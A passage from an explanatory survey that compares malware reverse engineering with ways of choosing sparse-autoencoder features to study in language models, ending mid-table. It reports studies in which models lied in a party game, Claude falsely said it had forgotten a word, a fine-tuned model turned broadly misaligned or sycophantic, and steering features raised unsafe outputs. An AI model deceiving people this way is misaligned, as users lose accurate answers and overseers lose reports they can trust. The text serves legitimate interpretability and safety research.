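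Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they studied. Setting all dense features aside would discard real computation, much of which nobody understands yet, and would save little time. If 21 features are a fifth of the total, layer 25 has about 105 dense features, and one person could study them all in under three working days.

The closest counterparts to library functions are features already labelled in another dictionary. Hex-Rays' *Makesig* describes how reverse engineers can export the functions they have named in one version of a program and apply the names to the next version, provided the compiler settings have not changed too much. A researcher could similarly match a new dictionary against a labelled one and study only the features without a match. This would work well if separately trained dictionaries contained the same features.

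### Why labels transfer badly between dictionaries

Two programs built with the same library contain nearly the same bytes because both include a copy of it. Separately trained dictionaries are not copies of anything, and they number their features in an arbitrary order. Researchers therefore compare the features' directions, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

The similarity is 1 if the directions d and d′ are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Under a common rule, two features count as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between them.

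Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They matched the features in each pair to maximize average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared, compared with 42% in dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less.

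Many of the unshared features were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. Someone who had labelled only that dictionary would have no label to transfer to the court-citation feature.

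*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports more encouraging results. The researchers trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each for one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The different model and smaller dictionaries probably explain much of the contrast with the 2025 results, since both teams found that the exact method of pairing features made little difference. More training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8%, even with ten times as much training data.

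Across runs, the unstable features lay in roughly the same region of the space, which had fewer effective dimensions than the region occupied by the stable features. If that region were a flat plane, two dictionaries could both describe every point on it using axes at different angles, so a feature in one would not need to match any feature in the other. In a test with artificial data, 80 features with unrelated directions reappeared in almost every run, while 20 features confined to a plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The test shows that this mechanism can make features unstable, though the researchers do not claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model. Where it does apply, a researcher might recognise the plane in a new dictionary but could not transfer labels one feature at a time.

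Changing the size of a dictionary causes further problems. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary could be the correct one. They call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be divided further). Using GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, they inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of the inserted features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete, while others made it worse by duplicating what was already there.

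The larger dictionaries were not atomic. When the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on a dictionary's own feature directions, an "Einstein" feature broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity penalty can encourage such combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, of which two are active for a blue square. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so that only one is active, and the penalty favours this. The label "blue" from the small dictionary then has no single feature to go to in the larger one. (Splitting of this kind also complicates the question of what a list of features leaves out.)

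Researchers also have to decide how similar two features must be to count as a match. After exploring their data, Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 but at 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, which allows an angle of up to 66 degrees. If someone used such matches to exclude features, a lower threshold would exclude more of them but also produce more false matches. Hex-Rays could design FLIRT to avoid false matches because the fixed bytes of a library function either match or do not.

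### How much exclusion can achieve

Researchers can avoid the matching problem by using the same published dictionary. Each feature has the same number in every copy, so one person's label serves everyone. They could also make dictionaries more alike. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, dictionaries trained with the older penalty on activity had 81% stable features and 0.3% unstable ones, but their reconstructions were less accurate. The team also pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. This made it more stable with almost no loss of accuracy, but required training several dictionaries first.

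A model's own neurons are also fixed units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In their work on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had. Labels made for the original should therefore often remain useful, although a neuron whose function had changed would pose the same problem as an altered library. The neurons of two models trained separately from scratch do not correspond in this way.

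Excluding known library functions is fairly safe when checking whether a program is malware, provided the signatures come from clean copies of the libraries. It is unsafe when looking for security flaws. In neural networks, researchers who use the same dictionary can be sure they are looking at the same feature that was labelled, but the label may be an untested machine description, which is a weak reason to exclude the feature. Excluding features because they are dead, simple or dense is more like skipping a function because it looks dull than skipping one that has already been identified.

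Even a perfect filter would help less with a large dictionary than FLIRT does with a program. Suppose it could remove 99% of the 12 million alive features in Anthropic's largest 2024 dictionary without losing any relevant ones. One person would still need about ten years to study the remaining 120,000, and a random sample of 40 would cover only 0.03%. A researcher would still need a reason to study some of the remaining features before others.

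## Searching by readable clues

A *readable clue* is a visible detail that suggests what an item does before anyone has studied it. An import might show that a program can delete files, and a string might contain the address of a server. Checking such clues is the easiest way to decide which functions to read first. A neural network's features have no imports or strings, so researchers who want a quick impression of a feature rely on its label, if it has one, or on the text that activates it.

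### Where reverse engineers start

In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues watched 16 reverse engineers with at least three years' experience. Each picked a program they had recently analysed and repeated the analysis on a shared screen while the interviewer asked about their decisions.

Fifteen of the 16 participants began by listing the program's strings and API calls, which are mostly calls to imported functions. They used these lists to find the functions worth reading. One participant wanted to know how a program checked its licence. He ran it, saw a pop-up about the limits of the free version, and searched the code for the pop-up's text because he expected the check to be nearby. Participants looking for security flaws went to functions that manage memory, while malware analysts went to network calls.

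Experience guided most of these choices, but all 16 used simple rules when a program resembled nothing they had seen before. One said she would open the function list and start with the larger functions, which she found useful as long as she could tell the program's own code from library code. Another avoided any function that the program referred to 100 times, because it was probably an error check added by the compiler. That rule saves time, but it could also lead an analyst to skip something important, such as a decryption function that malware with encrypted strings may call from a hundred places.

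The sessions show which clues experienced people use and how they reason from them. Votipka and colleagues point out that the sessions cannot show how common a habit is or how well it works, and a participant who never mentioned a rule may still use it. The participants also chose their own examples and already knew how each analysis had ended. Nobody counted the relevant functions they missed by following their clues, so the share of relevant functions these methods find is unknown.

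In *An opinionated guide on how to reverse engineer software, part 1*, Stortz (2021) recommends against starting at a program's main function unless the program is very small, because the interesting code is usually far from it. He starts from the imports and finds the functions that call `read` or `fread`, which bring in data from outside.

### What people read and what they skip

In *RE-Mind* (2022), Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues recorded what people read instead of asking them. Their online disassembler blurred all the code except the basic block under the mouse pointer. (A basic block is a run of instructions with no jumps into or out of the middle.) The study covers 72 people who solved two puzzles. In each, they had to work out what would make a small program print "Success!!".

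The success message was a readable clue, because a participant could find the code that printed it and work backwards. Only 6 of the 33 experts and 2 of the 39 novices did this with the first program, and 8 experts and 5 novices with the second. Most people started at the main function and followed the calls forward. The researchers found no significant difference in solving time between the strategies. But the programs had only 6 and 14 functions, so going straight to the right function could save little reading.

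Experts read less than novices. The two programs contained 155 blocks, of which 94 mattered for the solution. The median expert never opened 24 of the blocks, compared with 6 for the median novice. Experts also dismissed about 22% of blocks after a single look of less than two seconds, while novices dismissed 7%. Experts were faster at everything, including deciding that a function was useless, but both groups spent nearly the same share of their time on irrelevant functions. In the first program, the share was 13.1% for experts and 12.5% for novices, and in the second it was 8.3% and 8.6%.

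Part of the contrast comes from how Mantovani and colleagues defined the groups. They counted anyone who took longer than 172 minutes as a novice, so they were partly comparing fast people with slow ones. The blurring also made it harder to glance around the code. Of the 95 people who responded to the invitation, 23 did not complete both puzzles. The results are good evidence that skilled people skip code, but weaker evidence about which clues they use to decide what to skip.

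### Why an import is a strong clue

An import's name is reliable because Windows uses it to find the function when the program starts. If a malware author replaced DeleteFileW in the import list with a harmless-looking invented name, the program would fail to start. Microsoft also fixes and documents what DeleteFileW does, so an analyst knows the effect of the call without reading the function's code. A malware author can add imports that the program never uses, but the analyst can check whether any function calls them.

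Strings are less reliable because some, such as error messages, can be misleading without affecting how the program runs. Others, such as the address of a server the program contacts, must be correct for it to work. Several clues together can still show what a function does. One participant in the study by Votipka and colleagues was looking at code from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He concluded that one function checked whether the computer was online, because it contained the addresses of well-known websites, tried to connect to each, and returned a non-zero value if it succeeded.

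An import identifies an operation but not its purpose. Backup software and ransomware both list folders, read files, encrypt them and write the results to disk, so they may import the same functions. To tell them apart, the analyst has to find out who gets the key and whether the user asked for the encryption. The import list helps the analyst find the functions where the answer might be.

A program can also hide its imports, so a missing import is poor evidence that the program cannot do something. The Windows function GetProcAddress finds another function by name while the program is running, so the other function need not appear in the import list. One participant who saw GetProcAddress in malware took it as a sign that the program was hiding suspicious calls. Harmless programs use it too, for example to check whether an older version of Windows has a particular function. Many malicious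 programs are also *packed*, with most of their code compressed or encrypted until they run. Analysts have to unpack them before they can read the strings and imports.

### How Anthropic searched its dictionaries in 2024

Templeton and colleagues had too many features to inspect one by one, so they developed several ways to search for particular concepts. The methods date from May 2024, but later selectors use similar ideas.

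Their main method was to write a prompt about the concept and see which features were most active on a chosen word. The table lists, in order, the five features most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The last column is a prediction, based on the features' descriptions, of what would happen with a prompt about the Brooklyn Bridge.

| Rank | What the feature responds to | Active on "the Brooklyn Bridge"? |
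|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Golden Gate Bridge | Perhaps weakly |
| 2 | The word "bridge" in several languages | Yes |
| 3 | Words in phrases involving "Golden Gate" | Probably not |
| 4 | The word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges | Yes |
| 5 | Names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square | Probably |

Here the wanted feature came first. Often, though, the strongest features responded to punctuation, grammar or individual words that had nothing to do with the concept. The team then used a set of positive prompts, which all contained the concept, and often a set of negative prompts, which did not. They kept feature i if

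fᵢ > 0 on every positive prompt, and fᵢ = 0 on every negative prompt

With "the Brooklyn Bridge" as a negative prompt, this rule should remove features 2 and 4, and probably 5. A prompt about Golden Gate Park should remove feature 3. But the rule might also remove feature 1, because Templeton and colleagues found that it was weakly active on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. A researcher could avoid this by ignoring weak activity, but would have to choose a threshold without knowing which features the rule would then remove.

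Reverse engineers can similarly compare two runs of a program. One participant in the 16-person study used Lighthouse, a disassembler plugin that can show which blocks of code ran in one recording but not in another. Pressing a button in only one of two otherwise identical runs should reveal the code that handles the button, much as a pair of prompts that differ in one concept should reveal the features for that concept.

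In one case, Templeton and colleagues trained a *linear classifier* on a small set of secure and vulnerable code samples. Such a classifier computes

score = b + Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ

and learns the weights wᵢ and the constant b that best separate the two kinds of code. Features with large weights are candidates for study. The search led to a feature for security vulnerabilities, and when the team forced it to five times its normal maximum, the model wrote code with a buffer overflow. They also looked at the *nearest neighbours* of features they already knew, meaning the features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity to them. Another method, attribution, ranked features by their estimated effect on the output instead of by the text that activated them.

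Machine-written labels made all these searches much more effective, because the team could see at a glance what each feature probably represented. But searching with a prompt finds only features that are active on it. Someone looking for deception has to imagine the forms it might take and write prompts for each. The team sometimes asked Claude for examples, such as AI systems pretending to be good.

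### Safe-SAIL

Two later projects turned these searches into repeatable procedures for safety. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model. They collected 10,000 pairs of queries, each containing an original and a language model's rewrite that removed one concept and kept everything else as similar as possible. For example, "terrorist organizations" became "enemy forces" in a description of a shooting game.

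Suppose a feature fires on C of the n original queries in a category, and on D of the rewritten ones. Then

precision = C / (C + D)

recall = C / n

Weng and colleagues kept features with a precision above 0.75 and a recall above 0.2, where recall is measured for a single feature rather than a selector. They set the recall threshold low because a useful feature often covers only part of a category, such as one kind of insult. A feature that fires on 300 of 1,000 originals and 80 of the rewrites has a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.30, so it passes.

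Despite its high precision on balanced pairs, the same feature could be a poor monitor in ordinary use, where few queries concern the topic. If 10 of 1,000 queries did, and the feature fired at the same rates, it would fire on 3 relevant queries and about 79 others, for a precision of about 4%. The actual precision would probably be higher, because ordinary queries are less likely to trigger the feature than the rewrites, which are close copies of relevant queries.

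The published database contains 1,758 features with written descriptions. The number of features the procedure finds depends heavily on how researchers trained the dictionary. For one component of layer 17, dictionaries of 20,480 features yielded 366 safety-related features with 20 active features per token, 1,160 with 200, 264 with 1,000, and none with 2,000. Even a good selector may leave far more than 40 features to study.

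The team scored the descriptions by simulation, comparing predicted activity with real activity. Descriptions by DeepSeek-R1, the best of three models, had an average correlation of about 0.33. To test whether the automatic scores agreed with human judgement, annotators also marked, token by token, where they expected 200 randomly chosen features to fire.

The team tested the effects of two features by steering. Raising a pornography feature increased the share of unsafe responses from 22% to 74%. At that strength, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 50% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Raising a profanity feature increased unsafe responses to abusive English queries from 0% to 98%, with a smaller drop in the MMLU score, to 38%. These tests are useful causal checks on two features, but the evidence for most of the other 1,756 is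 a correlation with certain kinds of text.

### SAFER

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, studied a reward model, which scores possible answers so that developers can train another model to give better ones. Their data consisted of prompts with two answers each, one chosen as better and safer and one rejected. For each of the 16,384 features in a dictionary, they added up its activity over all the chosen answers (h⁺) and all the rejected answers (h⁻), measuring it at the last token of each sentence. The feature's score was

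s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. C stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 200/500, or 0.4. One with totals of 3 and 0 scores only 3/103, or about 0.03, although without C it would score a perfect 1.

The team ranked features by the absolute value of s. GPT-4o then rated the top features' relevance to safety from 1 to 5, based on text that activated them. All 32 features in the final set had the top rating. The rating step removes features that separate the answers for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a difference in style.

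As a check, Shi and colleagues compared the 100 features with the highest contrast scores with 100 chosen at random. GPT-4o rated most of the first group near 5, while its ratings of the random group varied widely. The contrast scores helped find relevant features but probably missed some. On a separate sample of 500 features, people and GPT-4o gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points.

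In a more demanding check, the team used the 32 features to find the training examples that contributed most to learning safety, reversed the preferred answer in the top 5%, and trained a new reward model. The safety test score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while the score for ordinary chat rose from 89.4 to 91.3. Reversing a random 5% left the safety score at 92.8. Together, the selected features did track something the model used to learn about safety, but the experiment does not establish that each feature's label is right, because it used all 32 at once.

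The top-ranked feature shows why that matters. GPT-4o described it as content that takes part in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its score of +0.59 means it was more active on the chosen answers, possibly because a good refusal often names the harm. A reader with only the label would probably have expected the feature to be more active on bad answers.

### A label is weaker evidence than an import

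Windows uses an import's name to run the program. The labels that researchers give a language model's features play no part in running the model, so swapping two labels on Neuronpedia would not change its behavior. A label is a guess from examples and can be wrong. For example, a feature labeled "web development" responded only to the programming language Dart. The closest counterpart to a feature label in a program is a function name suggested by a language model.

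An import's name also describes what the call does, while a feature's label usually describes what activates the feature. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested how often what activates a feature matches its effect on the output in Google's Gemma 2 models. They examined 100 random features from each layer (2,600 in the 2B model and 4,200 in the 9B model). For each feature, they identified the words its direction favoured in the model's vocabulary. One score measured whether the feature activated on those words, and another measured whether raising its activity made the model more likely to produce them.

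Few features scored highly both for detecting words in the input and for making the model output particular words. Features in early layers mostly did the first, while many in later layers did the second. One early feature fired on the word "primary", but moderate steering with it did not make the model write about anything primary, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A later feature made the model write about hair, although the words that activated it were not hair words. The test covers only effects on particular words, so it could miss a feature that changes tone or reasoning. Still, someone who searches labels for features that cause a behaviour may mostly find features that detect it in text.

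### Text about deception and the act of deceiving

A feature that fires on text about deception is more like a string in a compiled program than an import. Antivirus software may contain the names of many viruses because it has to recognise them. A language model likewise needs to represent lies to summarise a spy novel or refuse to help with a fraud. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude about itself, the active features included some for destructive AI, consciousness and ghosts. The researchers warned against taking this as a sign of bad intentions, since a model might use a feature for harmful AI while explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

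Features for a harmful topic can even be less active when the model gives a harmful answer. Weng and colleagues gave their model the same request about child sexual exploitation in several languages. In English, features for exploitation were active and the model refused. In Hindi, several of those features were much weaker or inactive, and the model gave a harmful answer. Someone watching for high activity in these features would have been more likely to flag the refusal than the harmful answer.

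*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of deception labels. The researchers gave 38 models the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly led one team. The other players asked which team it was on, and an honest answer would probably lose it the game. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers then looked at features in Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries that had automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Most of these features stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only a feature labelled as secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

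They also steered more than 100 deception-related features in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The model kept lying even when they turned a feature all the way down or up. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

These results are preliminary. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and the failure has several possible explanations. The labels may have been wrong, or the lying may have depended on many features at once. The model may also have represented a lie in a party game as ordinary play, in which case features for betrayal would not be expected to activate. Still, the experiment gives clear reason not to treat inactive "deception" features as evidence of honesty.

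The label of a feature that affects dishonesty may not mention dishonesty. Templeton and colleagues told Claude to forget a word, and it claimed it had, although it could not. They examined the features active just before this false reply and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Raising that feature to twice its normal maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. A search of the labels for "lying" or "deception" would have missed this feature.

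Comparing harmful and harmless behaviour can find features of this kind because the features don't have to look relevant. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) used harmful and harmless responses to select features to make a model safer. Of ten selected features, four were strongly active on text with recognisable safety content. The other six had no such clue and seemed to affect the surrounding conversation. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a method that selects features without using their labels. Its aim is to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the top feature often fired on text about free speech and freedom of assembly, and the second had no pattern the researchers could recognise. A filter like SAFER's, which keeps only features whose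 text looks relevant to safety, would probably have discarded the second one.

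## Ranking by effect on a chosen behaviour

A researcher can also pick something the model did, such as giving a dangerous answer, and rank the features by how much each one contributed to it. An analyst can rank a program's functions by their contribution to a behaviour in the same way. This method, called *selection by effect*, doesn't need labels or strings, so it can find items that look irrelevant.

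Ranking by effect differs from ranking by activity. A routine that copies memory may run a million times while the function that triggers the deletion of the user's files runs once. In a language model, a feature for punctuation can be strongly active but have almost no effect on the next word.

### Working back from what a program did

Suppose a program encrypts the documents on a test machine. The analyst runs it again in a virtual machine, with a debugger set to stop when the program calls the Windows function that writes to files. The debugger can then show the *call stack*, the chain of unfinished function calls that led to that point. The stack might contain the main function, one that searches folders and one that handles a single file. The analyst can read these three functions first, out of the 304 in the median program.

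The encryption routine may be missing from the chain because it had already finished. To find it, the analyst can locate the encrypted text in memory and rerun the program to see which instruction wrote the text there. The analyst can also record all the code that runs and rule out every function that did not run.

To test a suspected function, the analyst can make it return immediately and run the program again. If the documents stay readable, the encryption depended on that function. But disabling a function that reserves memory would also leave the documents readable, because the program would crash before encrypting them. The analyst therefore has to check that the rest of the program still works.

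Tracing can capture only behaviour that occurs. Malware may wait for a certain date, for a command from its server, or for signs that it is not in a virtual machine. If the condition is never met, the harmful code never runs and is missing from the recording. The functions in a recording are good candidates for explaining what happened, but the recording does not show what the other functions would do.

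### Switching features off and estimating the result

The same approach works for a network once the behaviour is expressed as a number. Language models give each possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*, before converting the scores to probabilities. To find out why a model answered "Sacramento" and not "Albany", a researcher can use

m = logit(Sacramento) − logit(Albany)

*Ablation* means switching a feature off and measuring how the output changes. In the notation used earlier, feature i adds fᵢdᵢ to the model's activity x, where fᵢ is its activity and dᵢ its direction. Switching it off removes that term, so its effect is

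m(x) − m(x − fᵢdᵢ)

This takes one run of the model for each active feature on each token. With up to 300 active features per token, a 15-token prompt could require 4,500 runs.

*Attribution* estimates all these effects at once. It uses the gradient of m, written ∇m, a list of numbers that shows how fast m would rise if each entry of x increased slightly. If m changed at a constant rate, removing fᵢdᵢ would lower it by exactly

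attributionᵢ = fᵢ × (dᵢ · ∇m)

The model needs one forward run to compute its answer and one backward pass to compute the gradient. After that, scoring each feature requires only multiplying two lists of numbers.

Suppose one feature has an activity of 40, but its direction barely affects the answer (dᵢ · ∇m = 0.01), so its attribution is 0.4. Another has an activity of only 4, but dᵢ · ∇m = 0.5, so its attribution is 2. The second feature ranks higher by attribution even though the first is ten times as active. An attribution of 2 is large, because lowering m by 2 would make Sacramento about 7.4 times less likely relative to Albany.

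The estimate fails when the rate of change is not constant. Suppose m levels off at 5 once a feature's activity passes 3, and the activity is 10. A slight change in activity doesn't affect m, so the attribution is zero, even though switching the feature off might cut m from 5 to 0. One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between on and off. *RelP* (2025) replaces the plain gradient with coefficients from a method that passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer. The resulting estimates are closer to the measured effects and take a similar amount of computation.

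### Kobe Bryant and the capital of California

Templeton and colleagues tested attribution on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To answer, the model has to get from Bryant to California and then to Sacramento. They compared Sacramento with Albany, the model's most likely wrong answer among single-token capitals.

The five features with the largest ablation effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. Ranking by attribution gave the same top five in a slightly different order. Ranked by activity, the Lakers feature was 70th, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd, so a researcher who read the 40 most active features would have missed all three.

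The team also ablated every active feature, so each ranking can be compared with the measured effects. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active. If the ten with the largest effects are the relevant features and the budget is ten labels, recall is 80% for attribution and 30% for activity. Across this prompt and one about a man who wants to be alone, ablation effects correlated with attribution at about 0.81 and with activity at about 0.12.

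Attribution might have picked these features only because they are related to basketball and California. To check, the researchers asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, which is Boston. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected if the ranking reflects what the question requires.

Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the top features mostly represented the words of the prompt or the answer, with no interesting steps in between. They suspect that in those cases the model did most of its computation before or after the one layer they studied.

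### Debugging misaligned answers

OpenAI has used attribution to look for the causes of bad behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied a model that learned to give inaccurate health information and then began to misbehave more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of the model's answers, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt.

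Their version of attribution scores a whole answer instead of a single token. For each token of the prompt, the score of feature i is

δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((x − x̄) · dᵢ)

Here g is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer, and x̄ is the average activity over many other prompts. The loss falls as the answer becomes more likely, so the score is high if the direction dᵢ makes the answer more likely and is unusually strong in this prompt. They averaged the scores over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the aligned answer's score from the misaligned answer's, and averaged the differences over all pairs. The subtraction cancels much of what the two answers share, such as topic and language.

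They kept the 100 features with the largest differences, about 0.005% of the roughly 2 million in their typical dictionary. They then tested each one by steering, turning it down in the misaligned model or up in a separate model that behaved well, and used GPT-5 to grade the answers. Sampling and grading many answers for all 2 million features would have taken too much computation, so they needed a quicker way to choose which ones to test.

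For comparison, they made a second shortlist by *model diffing*, taking the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and the well-behaved one. The attribution shortlist had more features that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. They got the same result in a second case, using 148 pairs of answers, with a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed a user's beliefs. Attribution is a direct way to look for causes of a behaviour, whereas model diffing can select features that changed a lot during training but don't cause it. Attribution also works when there is only one version of the model.

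The same feature ranked first in both cases and had the strongest steering effect of any feature on either shortlist, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%. GPT-5 described the text that activated it most as long political arguments. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model wrote provocative and aggressive answers, often with violent rhetoric. As with Claude's feature for internal conflicts, a search of the labels would probably have missed it.

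The comparison covers two models, and the researchers tested a method they had chosen themselves. Nobody steered the features outside the shortlist, so the share of relevant features that reached it is unknown. The method also needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it cannot trace a misaligned answer that the model never gave during the study. Tracing a program has the same limit.

### From a list of features to a graph

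A ranking for one layer leaves out how features in different layers work together. In *attribution graphs*, each feature is a point, and an arrow from one feature to another shows how much the first contributed to the second. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes the method.

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and blocks of neurons called MLPs, which process each token separately. The team trained a dictionary of features to reproduce the MLPs' output, so that the features could replace the neurons. Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to every later layer. When the largest dictionary replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer research model, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

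Because 50% is too low for close study, the team adds correction terms for the prompt in question and keeps the attention patterns from the original run. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. With the attention patterns fixed, the arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = f(s) × w(s→t)

where f(s) is the activity of s, and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct connections from s to t. This is attribution again, with another feature in place of the final answer. The arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input, so the main approximation is now the substitute model. It can produce the right output by a different route from the original.

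Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To prune the graph, the team rescales the arrows into each point so that their absolute strengths add up to 1. It then adds up each feature's influence on the answer along every path. Suppose feature A supplies 40% of the answer's input directly and half of feature B's input, and B supplies the other 60% of the answer's input. A's influence is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The team keeps the most influential points until they account for about 80% of the total influence, then keeps the arrows that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph.

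Pruning typically removes about 90% of the points and 99.8% of the arrows. The table shows the results of different settings for one prompt, which asked for an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important points comes from features still in the graph. Input from pruned features and correction terms counts as unexplained.

| Influence kept | Points left | Completeness |
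|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 points to 55 makes it much easier to read but lowers its completeness by 0.17. Ameisen and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph manageable, and they call these thresholds arbitrary. On 20 prompts, a feature's influence in the graph predicted its ablation effect on the output better than its direct arrow to the answer did, and much better than its activity did. The influence of one feature on another also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. These results give some support to pruning by influence, but not to the exact cut-off.

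### How often the graphs are informative

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 30 million features. An average of 235 were active on each token, so a ten-token prompt would have about 2,350 active features. Pruning might reduce these to a few hundred, which one person could examine.

One graph shows how the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas fed into features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". The team then replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features from a similar prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph's explanation is a hypothesis, and this experiment tests it on the original model.

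Lindsey and colleagues judged the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is rough and subjective, but it gives some idea of how often a researcher can expect a readable explanation. The published cases are successes, and even their graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

Some failures occur because the method treats attention as fixed. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced answer B to a feature for text that follows "(B)". It did not show how the model identified B as correct, because that depended on attention. Correction terms can also hide the important part of the computation. For a disguised request for password-stealing software, they made up almost all the points on the disguised words, so the team could not trace why the model refused.

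A third problem is that the graph normally includes only active features. Claude has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model invents a fact about an unfamiliar person, it may be because one of the "unable to answer" features stayed off. A researcher can find such features by comparing a familiar name with an invented one, but has to suspect them first.

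Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed the first of these problems in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They explained attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and added the results to the graphs.

### Cheaper graphs and automatic grouping

By 2026, computing a graph had become fast for small language models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports times from a few seconds for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. The researchers traced back from only the 7,500 most influential features to save memory. Image models are slower. In *DifFRACT* (2026), graphs for the image generator FLUX.1[dev] took an average of 46 minutes each, and their scores had a median rank correlation of 0.64 with measured ablation effects.

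Reading the graph then takes longer than computing it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work for graphs made of neurons. It records which words of the prompt drove each neuron and which possible next words the neuron made more or less likely. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models write and score a description of each group. On the Dallas question, the system produced a group for Dallas and Texas without human help. Switching off this group in Llama 3.1 8B reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%.

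They also studied a prompt in which a hurried user complains of "ridiculous" advice and asks which of five leftover pills to take. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. The system sorted the neurons involved in about 150 variants of the prompt into 20 groups. The table shows how often answers to the original prompt were harmful when the researchers switched a group off or doubled its activity. They collected 50 answers for each setting. Without any change, 28% of answers were harmful.

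| Group's automatic label | Neurons | Harmful when off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

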